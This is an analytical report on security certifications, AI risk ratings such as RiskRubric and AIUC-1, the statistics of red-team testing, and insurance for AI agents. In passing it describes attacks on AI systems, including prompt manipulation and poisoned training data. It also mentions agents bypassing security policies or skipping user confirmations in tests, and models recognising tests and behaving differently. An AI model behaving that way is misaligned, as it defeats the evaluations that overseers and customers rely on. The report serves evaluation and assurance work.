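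The UK government reports that 38,591 basic certificates and 12,477 Plus certificates were issued in the year to June 2025. Certificate holders are still a small share of British organisations. In early 2024, just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate, which The Record, a cybersecurity news site, put at less than 1% of the more than five million eligible.

Companies such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard sell unsolicited ratings, which are numerical scores or letter grades that don't require the vendor's cooperation. Their software scans the internet for signs of poor security, such as out-of-date servers, badly configured email and malware traffic coming from a company's network. They sell the ratings largely to the people who rely on them, as John Moody did with his first bond grades. The ratings can change from day to day, whereas a SOC 2 report covers a period that has ended. But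 a scan from outside can't show which employees can open the payroll database, or whether the vendor cancels their passwords when they leave.

### Do certified companies have fewer breaches?

As in the lemons example, a certificate can show buyers which vendors are careful without making any vendor more careful. A lower breach rate among certified companies is therefore enough to guide a buyer's choice, but it doesn't show that certification makes companies safer.

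The best-known figure is for the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme. In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance, and that this helped prove the scheme worked. A UK government campaign in 2026 also cited the figure as proof. The data come from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies the certificate, according to the NCSC, Britain's national cybersecurity agency, so the source has an interest in the scheme.

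An earlier version of the figure was 80%. According to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), it came from comparing certified organisations with others that had the same insurance policy but no certificate. This rules out differences in insurance cover as an explanation, but not differences between the organisations.

Suppose careful organisations make 2 claims per 1,000 each year and careless ones make 48, with or without a certificate. Only careful organisations get certified, and those without a certificate are half careful and half careless. The uncertified group then averages 25 claims per 1,000, so certified organisations make 92% fewer claims even though the certificate prevented no attacks.

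Certification probably has some real effect on security. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the British government commissioned, cites a 2015 study in which the scheme's controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet, while none were mitigated without them. This is good evidence that the controls work when they are in place, but it doesn't show how many organisations adopted them because of the certificate or maintained them afterwards.

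Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 organisations that held or had once held a certificate, and 516 that never had. In the first group, 85% said the scheme had improved their understanding of cyber risks. But they also thought it highly likely that they would have introduced the controls without it. Pye Tait suggests that these organisations may already have been more inclined towards security, or may have been overconfident about what they would have done.

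Users of the scheme also worried more about an attack, at 5.8 out of 10 compared with 3.7 for the others. Pye Tait attributes this to greater awareness among users, but worried organisations may equally have been more likely to apply. Certification can also attract less trustworthy applicants. A study of the TRUSTe privacy seal found that websites with the seal were less trustworthy than those without it.

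Research on ISO/IEC 27001 has often measured investors' confidence instead of security. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 announcements by newly certified companies and found that their share prices rose by more than the market would explain. *The Effects of ISO 27001 Certificate and CSR Performance on Investors’ Responses* reports an online experiment with 202 people, in which a certificate from an independent body softened their reaction to a data breach. So a certificate may protect a company's reputation even after a breach.

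The industry's own evidence on breaches is weak. PECB, which sells training and certification in ISO standards, states its main claim in the title of *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015*. By PECB's count, only about 24,000 companies held the certificate in 2014, so a short list of large breaches could easily have included none of them by chance.

Outside-in scores, which rate a company's security from externally visible data, have larger samples, but much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them. SecurityScorecard has advertised that companies it grades F are 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as those it grades A. In 2022 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared Bitsight's data with its own records and found a significant correlation with security incidents. Such correlations are useful to an insurer with thousands of customers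 but less decisive for someone choosing a single vendor. If 0.5% of A-rated companies had a breach each year, 6.9% of F-rated ones would, and the other 93% would have none. The correlations also don't show that fixing the problems a scanner detects would make a company safer.

SOC 2 is harder to study because the reports are confidential. Schoenfeld had to collect the data by hand because the vast majority of companies in the sample did not say online whether they had a report. The study covers who buys SOC audits and how much they pay, but does not test whether the audits prevent breaches.

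The best evidence of cause and effect comes from a related kind of audit, the ordinary financial audit, in which accountants also check who can alter a company's data. Liu (2020), in *Do Auditors Help Prevent Data Breaches?*, compared clients of audit firms before and after the firms' first inspections by an American regulator. The regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, first inspected different firms at different times. After a firm's first inspection, its clients became less likely to have a data breach than clients of firms not yet inspected. Because the regulator set the timing, this difference is hard to explain by careful companies choosing better auditors.

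Liu also found that when an auditor had a failure at one client, breaches became less common among its other clients. The funders included the University of Chicago's business school and the Deloitte Foundation, which has ties to one of the largest audit firms. The results suggest that audits can improve security, and do so better when someone inspects the auditors, but they do not show that SOC 2 works.

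### What the SOC 2 criteria leave out about AI

A vendor that adds an AI assistant to its payroll software already has to control who can use and change it, provided the assistant is within the scope of its SOC 2 report. But the AICPA wrote the current criteria for information systems in general, and they do not specifically address whether an outsider could trick the assistant into revealing salaries or whether someone has corrupted its training data. The last update came in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. That update left the criteria unchanged and revised only the accompanying "points of focus", which are notes on what companies and auditors should consider (EY, 2022).

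In October 2026 the AICPA proposed a larger revision that would reorganise the SOC 2 criteria and add points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, corrupted training data, and the disclosure of AI-generated output (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). In November it also proposed changes to the criteria for describing a system (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). It is separately offering an AI certification with the company behind AIUC-1 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

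Vendors may not have to address every new point of focus. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* summarises the existing guidance, which lets a vendor's controls leave some points unaddressed as long as the vendor and its auditor conclude that the criteria are met. If that rule stays, a vendor could get a clean report without any specific defence against prompt manipulation. The vendor would also still decide whether the report covered its AI assistant.

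The changes will also take time. The AICPA is accepting comments on the proposed criteria until January 15, 2027. The criteria would apply to examinations that start on or after December 31, 2027, although vendors could adopt them sooner. A twelve-month Type II examination that started on that date would produce a report around the beginning of 2029.

### What buyers enforce

To learn about risk from a SOC 2 report, a customer would check which systems it covered, who the auditor was, which tests failed and whether the tests suited the vendor's business. Some customers do this and reject poor reports. But many vendors want a report mainly to satisfy a contract, and a cheap one may be enough for that, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*.

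Dozens of software companies now help vendors prepare for SOC 2. Their tools can save work by collecting evidence automatically. But some of these companies promise results in weeks or hours and refer customers to accountants who sign reports in bulk. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from such a source might be identical except for the client's logo. In 2026, critics accused one compliance start-up, Delve, of producing fake reports. Pawlicki says most service organisations hire credible auditors.

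The AICPA has since told the accountants who review other firms' work to look for this pattern. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that examining one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If reviewers see warning signs, they may compare about five, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. A customer could hardly make this comparison, because it normally sees only its own vendor's report.

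New California rules require more than many customers do. From 2027, some large companies that handle Californians' personal data must have an independent auditor examine 18 areas of their security. McDermott Will & Schulte's *2027 Privacy And Data Security Horizon Scan* (2026) advises companies that their existing SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 work can give them a head start, but that reused assessments often lack sufficient auditor independence and rely too much on managers' statements instead of tested evidence.

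Purchasing departments have good reasons to ask only whether a vendor has a SOC 2 report. They may handle hundreds of vendors, and a manager with a report on file can show that the company followed its own policy. Zeltser says SOC 2 has become a checkbox in many purchasing questionnaires, and that having a report no longer sets a vendor apart. A vendor whose customer checks only for a report will make the same sale with the weakest acceptable one as with the best. It therefore has less reason to keep improving than a borrower, who pays less interest with a better credit rating.

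## Whether the risk of an AI system can be put into a number or a grade

Customers willing to pay more for a safer AI product would need a rating that reflects its risk. Credit ratings reflect the risk of loans reasonably well. Several firms now publish scores and grades for AI, but they lack much of what makes credit risk measurable.

### What a risk number needs

An analyst who says that a company has a 2% chance of default this year needs four things to support this estimate. The first is a definition of the harmful event that is clear enough for two observers to agree on whether it happened. The second is a *unit of exposure*, such as a year, a loan or a conversation, because a 2% chance per year is a much smaller risk than a 2% chance per day. The third is a record of outcomes in similar cases, and the fourth is a check of the estimates against that record. The estimates are *calibrated*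 if about 2% of the companies with a 2% estimate do default.

| | Harmful event | Unit of exposure | Record of outcomes | Check of calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | A missed payment | One borrower for one year | Thousands of borrowers over a century | Agencies publish default rates by grade |
| Data breach | Unauthorised access, which companies may discover late or never | One company for one year | Incomplete, but large enough to study | Possible for large groups of companies |
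| Costly agent error | Depends on what the agent may do | One task or conversation | Mostly in companies' private logs | Possible for one company and one task |
| Catastrophe | Disputed, and could take many forms | Unclear: a use, a model or a year | Almost none | Impossible in practice |

Errors by AI agents are fairly easy to measure when they are narrowly defined. Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds. The shop could define an error as a refund of more than $100 that its policy doesn't allow, and use its accounts to count errors per conversation. After a few months it would have a decent estimate of the error rate. But another shop with the same AI model, a higher refund limit and a different policy couldn't use that estimate, because much of the risk comes from how each shop sets up its agent.

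Developers don't always report the share of a model's responses that are harmful, which is the figure that matters to users. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Testers tried 328 prompts and found four that drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But they had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore estimate only the share of prompts that sometimes produce harm.

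We would learn little about the risk of a catastrophe even from a long record. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 100 per year and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. The chance of thirty years without a catastrophe would be 74% under the higher estimate and 97% under the lower one. Such a record would be likely under either estimate, so the experts could still disagree by nearly a factor of ten afterwards.

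### What 5,000 clean trials show

Testing can partly replace a record of outcomes. If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before a clean run would have less than a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes 5,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 600 failures. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. With fewer trials, the bound is much higher. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives it as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50.

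Whether 600 failures in a million is acceptable depends on what each failure costs. Six hundred mistaken $20 refunds would cost $12,000, while 600 destroyed databases worth $100,000 each would cost $60 million.

Kaur also works out how often an unsafe system would pass. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has only a 0.7% chance of completing 5,000 trials without a failure, but the chance is 61% for one that fails once in 10,000 uses and 95% for one that fails once in 100,000. A tester would need about 300,000 trials to bring that last figure below 5%. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, far too few to rule out such rare failures. But seven of the eight have at least the 299 items needed to rule out a failure that occurs once in 100 uses.

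These figures assume that the trials are independent, but testers often write a few hundred templates and vary the wording. A model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others too, so each extra version adds less information. Kaur uses a standard correction. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the effective number of trials falls by a factor of

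1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4

On that basis, 5,000 prompts are worth about 1,470 independent ones. The upper bound rises to roughly 0.2%, or 2,000 failures in a million uses. (The correction is only approximate for very rare events.)

Testers may also worry about kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session will produce a new kind of failure. It builds on a 1953 method that can also estimate how likely a naturalist is to meet an unrecorded species. In the simplest version, testers count the kinds of failure that have occurred exactly once and divide by the number of sessions. If 5,000 sessions with a coding agent produced ten kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance of a new kind in the next session would be about 10 in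 5,000, or 0.2%.

Developers tend to keep checking their results and stop testing when the numbers look good, which makes an ordinary statistical bound invalid. Li and colleagues derive a bound that stays valid whenever the developer stops. On records of real coding sessions, it gave tighter results than simpler methods. The method still requires a rule for what counts as a failure and for when two failures are of the same kind. The inputs also have to come from real use, or differ from it in a known way. The method counts failures by frequency, not by damage, so a rare failure that wipes a company's servers adds no more to the total than an equally rare formatting mistake.

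### When the tests don't resemble use

The bound of 3 in 5,000 applies only to uses that resemble the tests. Suppose an AI booking system fails on one in ten requests that cross a time zone, and on no others. If none of the testers' 5,000 requests cross a time zone but a fifth of customers' requests do, the system will pass every test and then fail about 20,000 times in a million uses.

Safety tests often differ from ordinary use on purpose. In *red-teaming*, testers attack a system to try to make it misbehave. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The tests' designers wanted to imitate attackers, not ordinary customers, so this difference isn't a fault. But Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks,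 so it is hard to say how well the tests imitate attackers.

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of their attempts that worked. To turn this into a failure rate in use, an assessor has to know how often people will attack the system. If attacks succeed 20% of the time, they will cause two failures per million uses when one use in 100,000 is an attack, and 2,000 when one use in 100 is. Attackers can also keep trying, and an attack that works 1% of the time has an 87% chance of working at least once in 200 independent attempts.

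Comparing success rates from different red teams is also risky. Microsoft researchers concluded in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that the conditions for a valid comparison are rarely met.

An assessor can still learn more from a few skilled attacks than from thousands of routine prompts. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign is run on a new model, it is nine times as likely to fail if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If it instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, failure would be only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model. To learn these rates, an assessor would need to try its methods on models already known to be safe or unsafe. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models with known dangerous abilities, but almost none report how often their tests detect those abilities.

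Statistical certificates can make such results look firmer than they are. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies bounds on the chance that an agent will complete a multi-step task within a limited number of attempts, which matters when the task is dangerous. It warns that people may mistake these bounds for unconditional claims of safety, when the bounds depend on assumptions that audits don't test.

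### How RiskRubric grades a model

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit organisation that promotes security in cloud computing and AI, publishes RiskRubric, a set of public grades for AI models. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) describes RiskRubric's six original "pillars". For transparency, assessors check what the developer has published about its data, training and licence terms. For reliability, they run more than 1,000 prompts and measure how much the answers vary. For security, they try to manipulate the model with hostile instructions. They also test for leaks of private data and try to get harmful content past the model's filters. For reputation, they look at the model's history.

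A formula combines the results into a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. In September 2025, scores ran from 47 to 94 with a median of 81, and 54% of models had an A or a B, according to Hugging Face's *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025). (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)

A RiskRubric score of 81 averages marks for a developer's paperwork with marks for its model's behaviour. It isn't based on a single harmful event or unit of exposure, so it doesn't estimate how often something will go wrong. A developer could raise its score by publishing more about its training data without changing the model. The reliability tests partly reward consistency, so a model that always made the same mistake could do well on them. However, *RiskRubric* (Reavis, 2025) describes a separate check for false answers, which compares a model's answers with trusted references.

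The number of tests matters too. RiskRubric launched with more than 200 adversarial prompts per model. If a model resisted all of 200 independent prompts, the upper bound on the success rate of similar attacks would still be about 1.5%. The details behind a grade may be more useful than the grade. Reavis says security teams can read transcripts of the attacks that worked and design defences against them.

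In June 2026 the CSA announced a new version of RiskRubric that also covers AI agents and the servers that connect models to tools. Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, says the new version drops the reputation pillar, which mixed the vendor's track record with the model's behaviour. A new pillar, excessive agency, covers whether a system stays within its assigned scope. The table applies the old and new weights to two invented models.

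| Pillar | Old weight | New weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15% | 16% | 70 | 80 |
| Reliability | 20% | 16% | 90 | 80 |
| Security | 25% | 20% | 90 | 80 |
| Privacy | 20% | 16% | 90 | 80 |
| Safety | 15% | 16% | 70 | 80 |
| Reputation | 5% | 0% | 90 | 80 |
| Excessive agency | 0% | 16% | 30 | 90 |
| **Old score** | | | **84** | **80** |
| **New score** | | | **74** | **81.6** |

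Model A led by 4 points under the old weights and trails by 7.6 under the new ones, although neither model has changed. Hugging Face suggested 75 as a possible minimum score for procurement. A company with that rule would have bought Model A before the update and rejected it afterwards. Model A's poor result on the new pillar causes the reversal, since it would still be ahead on the other pillars alone. (The new method also adjusts for the type of system, so real scores may move differently.)

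The new weights may well be better, because an agent that goes beyond its instructions can do a lot of damage and the old score had no pillar for this. But Catteddu justifies the change by pointing to how companies now use AI and which threats have become common, not to a record of incidents. SecurityScorecard's *A Deep Dive in Scoring Methodology* (2025) says its weights reflect how closely each security problem correlates with breaches, so the company can check whether new weights predict breaches better than old ones. Without similar data for AI models, giving excessive agency 16% instead of 10% or 30% is a matter of judgment.

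The Cloud Security Alliance now describes its scores as a measure of "residual risk", based on impact, likelihood and attack success rates (*RiskRubric Scoring Methodology*, 2026). This resembles a lender's expected loss, but a lender can check both the chance of default and the size of the loss against past loans.

Several organisations will now run the tests, and a "confidence index" will show how many contributed to a score. Each must get stable results when it retests the same system. That should reduce random error, but stable results can still be consistently too high or too low. Testers who share a methodology may also miss the same problems.

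### Why raters disagree

If several firms grade the same AI system, customers might hope to learn from whether the grades agree. Investors have already tried this with ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance performance. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six large ESG raters on 924 companies. The correlation between two raters' scores, where 1 means that they move together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated, ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. For credit ratings, the correlation was 0.99.

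Berg and colleagues sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories to find out why raters disagree. Differences in *measurement* accounted for 56% of the disagreement. One rater might judge a company's treatment of workers by how many leave, and another by how many sue it. Differences in *scope*, such as whether a rating covers lobbying at all, accounted for 38%, and differences in *weight* for only 6%. An alternative calculation made scope about as important as measurement, but weight still mattered little. Agreeing on common weights would therefore remove little of the disagreement.

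Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a company that scored well with a rater in one category tended to score well with the same rater in others. An analyst's general impression of a company may affect its score in each category. Some raters also give a company a poor score when it leaves a question unanswered, whatever its performance.

They give two reasons why credit raters agree so much more than ESG raters. Default has a fairly clear definition, while people disagree about what good ESG performance is, and financial reporting has had a century to mature. AI safety looks more like ESG on both counts, so AI raters will probably disagree a lot even if they are honest and competent.

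AI ratings already vary widely in what they cover. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) grades models on human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and the avoidance of socially harmful actions. *New model risk scoring for AI models in Evo* (2026), from the security company Snyk, describes scores based on how easily attackers can manipulate a model and how much damage would follow. A model could easily do well under one system and badly under the other.

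Raters who all try to measure the safety of AI agents might still disagree. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) tested twelve models on four benchmarks and found that the rankings agreed no better than random ones would. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two benchmarks and the safest on another. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found similar disagreement among three benchmarks and 18 models, but points out that this doesn't invalidate any of them, because they measure different behaviours. For example, a model that refuses to help criminals may still be easy to trick with a malicious email.

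Safety seems especially hard to put into one number, perhaps because the word covers too many things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that tests of the same ability tended to rank models alike, while tests with the same safety label did not.

Even on a single benchmark, small choices in scoring can change how models rank. Assessors often use another AI model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and some answers are ambiguous. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) varied how the ambiguous answers counted on HarmBench. The average model's rank moved across a range of 7.4 places out of 16 with a GPT model as the judge, and 4.5 places with a Llama model. On a simpler test, the range was only about one place.

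Ratings can be useful even when raters disagree. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG scores still contain some information, particularly about share returns. They oppose forcing raters to use one standard, because it would lock in an imperfect measure and discourage anyone from improving it. The same could be true of AI grades, though customers would then have to put up with conflicting grades for some time.

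### What evaluators said in 2026

People who test AI systems are fairly open about these limits. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says results become less accurate as testers move from single models to whole systems and groups of agents, because each step adds more sources of variation.

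The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evaluation gap". It cites a medical study in which models that did well on benchmarks still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Some of the gap comes from what testers choose to look for. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that the harms that tests miss are concentrated in languages other than English and in non-Western settings. An agent can also score well while behaving badly. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), agents may break rules during a test that are important in the real setting, for instance by bypassing security policies or skipping a step where the user should confirm an action. Models also increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them, which makes any verdict based on that behaviour less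 reliable.

Evaluators often have little time as well. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. A voluntary standard for evaluators says at least 20 are often needed.

Evaluators still see some value in their work. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI research non-profit, says test results are among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they aren't doing it in pursuit of long-term goals.

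Any verdict also goes out of date. A bond rating can stay accurate for months because a company's finances usually change slowly. A vendor that updates its AI agent every week will release about 50 new versions during a one-year certificate. The 5,000 clean trials tested only the original version, so the bound applies to later versions only if the updates didn't make failures more likely, which is what the customer wants to know. The risk can also change without a new model, for example when a company gives its refund agent access to email.

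Automated tests help keep grades current because assessors can repeat them cheaply. RiskRubric updated its grades monthly at launch, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) says models are scored daily. But developers can learn to pass a test that never changes, and changing the test makes scores harder to compare from year to year.

### When a rough grade is enough

Defenders of AI grades could reply that Moody's doesn't publish probabilities of default with its ratings either, and that a restaurant inspector can close a rat-infested kitchen without being able to estimate a diner's chance of food poisoning. This is a good reply for some uses of a grade.

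Grading works best for setting a minimum that a product has to reach. Suppose 20 out of 100 models are badly insecure, and a crude test rejects half of them along with 5% of the others. A customer who chooses at random from the models that pass has a 12% chance of getting an insecure one, down from 20%. The test achieves this without anyone having to estimate the probability of harm for a particular model.

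A failed test is often better evidence than a passed one. Kaur notes that a harmful output that testers can reproduce shows the model can produce it, while a clean run can't show that the model is incapable of it. LineaEDP's *Sicurezza delle applicazioni GenAI* reports that Deloitte and the CSA now offer a badge for systems that reach RiskRubric's thresholds. A customer could reasonably avoid systems that fell short, but it would be rash to give a system access to payroll data just because it had the badge.

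A ranking can help a customer choose between products for the same job if the tests resemble that job and the scores are far apart. Small gaps may mean nothing. EuroSafeAI gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 an A with 81 points and Claude Opus 4.6 a B with 79, but calls these scores preliminary. *Physical AI* notes that even success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials may differ only by chance. A developer can also use a rough score to check whether a new version of its product does worse on the same tests.

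An insurer needs a probability, not just a ranking. To cover a loss of $1 million, it has to charge at least $100 a year if the annual chance of a claim is 1 in 10,000, and $1,000 if it is 1 in 1,000, and a grade of B could fit either. Similarly, a hospital that wants to know whether an AI system is safer than its current staff needs error rates for both on the same patients.

A rough grade is least useful for catastrophic risks, because even the best-ranked model might be too dangerous to release. Kaur argues that for harms too rare to test, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence. An assessor can check, for example, whether a developer protects its models from theft and whether anyone at the company has the power to stop a release, but neither check gives a probability of catastrophe.

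## Certificates and insurance for AI agents

An insurer that covers AI agents has to set a price even if nobody can measure the risk well, and it loses money if the price is too low. It therefore has a stronger reason than most assessors to find out how often agents fail. Combining inspection with insurance is an idea much older than AI, and a few start-ups now inspect AI agents and insure against their mistakes.

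### Inspection and insurance before AI

Steam boilers exploded regularly in the nineteenth century and killed factory workers and steamboat passengers. In 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut and sold policies that included regular visits from an engineer. That year, after an explosion at a brewery in Mannheim, German boiler owners formed an association that employed its own inspectors. Similar associations spread across Germany, and states began to accept their inspections in place of official ones. They grew into today's TÜV companies, which test cars, lifts and much else. In the 1890s, American fire insurers worried about electric wiring funded the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories.

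In each case, the people who paid for the inspections would also have lost money in an accident. Suppose an insurer covers a boiler for $1 million, and a careful inspection cuts the yearly chance of an explosion from 1% to 0.5%. The inspection saves the insurer $5,000 a year in expected claims, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. An inspector who earns a flat fee gets none of that $5,000, and may lose a customer by failing the boiler.

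But the insurer cares only about the damage it has to pay for. If the policy paid at most $100,000, the same inspection would save the insurer $500, although an explosion would do just as much harm. An insurer can also protect itself by charging more or refusing cover, without making anything safer, and it may well prefer this when nobody knows how to prevent the accidents.

The Hartford company still exists as HSB, part of the German reinsurer Munich Re. According to InsureYourAgent, a website about insurance for AI agents, HSB launched AI liability insurance for small American firms in March 2026.

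### How an agent gets an AIUC-1 certificate

The best-known attempt to revive this model is AIUC-1. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reports that AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of Anthropic. His co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, had been chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. Kvist cites Underwriters Laboratories, Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company and the crash tests that car insurers developed as precedents.

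Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls in AIUC-1, across six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. For example, a customer-service agent that can issue refunds might leak one customer's address to another (data and privacy), wrongly pay out in response to a cleverly worded message (security), give dangerous advice (safety), or invent a refund policy (reliability). Accountability covers whether the vendor can trace who authorised a payment, and society covers wider harms such as discrimination.

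Kvist and Dattani described the process in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host has invested in AIUC. AIUC first compares the vendor's existing safeguards with the standard to estimate how much work the vendor has to do. The vendor pays a yearly fee, which Kvist put broadly in the five or six figures.

An outside auditor then checks whether the safeguards exist. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that does these audits, says auditors review production code, configuration and logs. If a vendor says that a filter blocks invented answers, the auditor can check the code to see whether the filter is there and switched on. The auditor also reads policies, such as the plan for responding to incidents.

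AIUC itself tests whether the safeguards work. It attacks the agent with thousands of prompts based on research papers and real incidents, such as Air Canada's chatbot making up a refund policy. AI systems run the tests and analyse the results, and people make the final check, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* (2026). Vendors usually go through several rounds. Kvist says that up to 25% of certain attacks succeed in the first round, and fixes often cut that rate by 90%.

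A 90% cut is an improvement, but it would still leave 2.5% of those attacks working. An attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. The vendor also sees the first round's results before making its fixes, so some of the gain may come from tailoring the fixes to the test. The podcast's host brought up a paper in which human attackers got past every defence they tried. Kvist replied that there was no neat answer, and that how much testing is enough depends partly on what customers will pay for.

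AIUC issues the certificate, which lasts a year. Every quarter, it repeats the technical tests and revises the standard. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents, according to *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide from Mindgard, which sells AI security testing. Mindgard also says AIUC has not published what happens to a certificate if the agent fails a quarterly test. Until it does, customers can't assume that an agent with a valid certificate passed its latest test. Zeltser advises them to ask for the results.

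Customers can get a detailed report as well as the certificate. The show notes for *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with guests from AIUC and the audit firm Schellman, describe a 100-page report that replaces about 70% of the usual exchange of questionnaires. As with SOC 2, the report may be worth paying for even if the certificate isn't a very good measure of risk.

AIUC-1 often doesn't set a level of safety. Kvist says much of the standard is about disclosure, since a hospital and a retailer will accept different risks. A customer who doesn't read the vendor's disclosures in the report therefore misses much of what the certification process produces.

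### The ElevenLabs policy

A vendor with a certificate can apply for insurance. AIUC ties the price and availability of cover to the audit results, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Dattani says insurers can use the tests to estimate how often an agent will fail, and their experience of data leaks and lawsuits to estimate what each failure would cost. The cost estimate sounds reasonable, but frequency is harder to estimate because the number of claims also depends on how often people try the attacks that work in tests.

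ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to take out such a policy. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) announced it on February 11. Businesses use ElevenLabs' voice agents to answer customers' calls, make sales and book appointments. ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, "confirming their robustness". It doesn't say how many tests they failed, or how AIUC divided the tests among the categories. If AIUC divided them evenly, each category had about 417 tests, and agents that passed every test in a category could still fail in up to about 0.7% of similar attempts.

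The announcement gives the example of an agent that tells a customer something false. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, says the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from such false statements. If a voice agent promised callers a discount that didn't exist, the policy might pay for the discounts the business had to honour.

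Unnamed "leading insurers" provide the cover. Neither company's announcement gives the premium, the maximum payout, the share of each loss that ElevenLabs or its customers must bear, or the exclusions. Without these terms, readers can't tell how much the policy is worth or how confident the insurers are in the tests. A $50 million limit with few exclusions would show a lot of confidence, while a $500,000 limit with many exclusions could make the policy little more than marketing.

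It is also unclear how many agents the policy covers. ElevenLabs says its technology powers more than three million voice agents and that these "can now be insured". But it says agents built on its platform are only up to 75% of the way to certification, and that customers can complete the rest in weeks. One customer, whose agent handles property inquiries, took four weeks. So probably few of the three million agents are certified or insured yet. Certifying each agent separately makes sense, since each business gives its agent different instructions, data and powers.

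The policy was a first for AIUC-1, but other insurers had covered AI errors before. The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* describes cover that the start-up Armilla had developed with insurers at Lloyd's of London. The cover pays legal costs and compensation if a chatbot performs far worse than expected. If a chatbot normally answers correctly 95% of the time, a fall to 80% might trigger the Armilla policy, but a single invented discount might not if accuracy stayed at 95%.

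### Who has adopted it

Some well-known companies have certificates, though there are still few public examples. Fieldguide, which makes AI agents for auditors, got one in May after an audit by Schellman (Fieldguide, 2026). In August KPMG announced a certificate for an internal agent that interviews staff by voice to collect their expertise. A KPMG representative told CFO Dive that the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but didn't eliminate risk. Sensiba has audited Cresta, which sells AI for customer service. In June the Cloud Security Alliance, the non-profit that publishes RiskRubric, added AIUC-1 certificates to its public registry of security assessments (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

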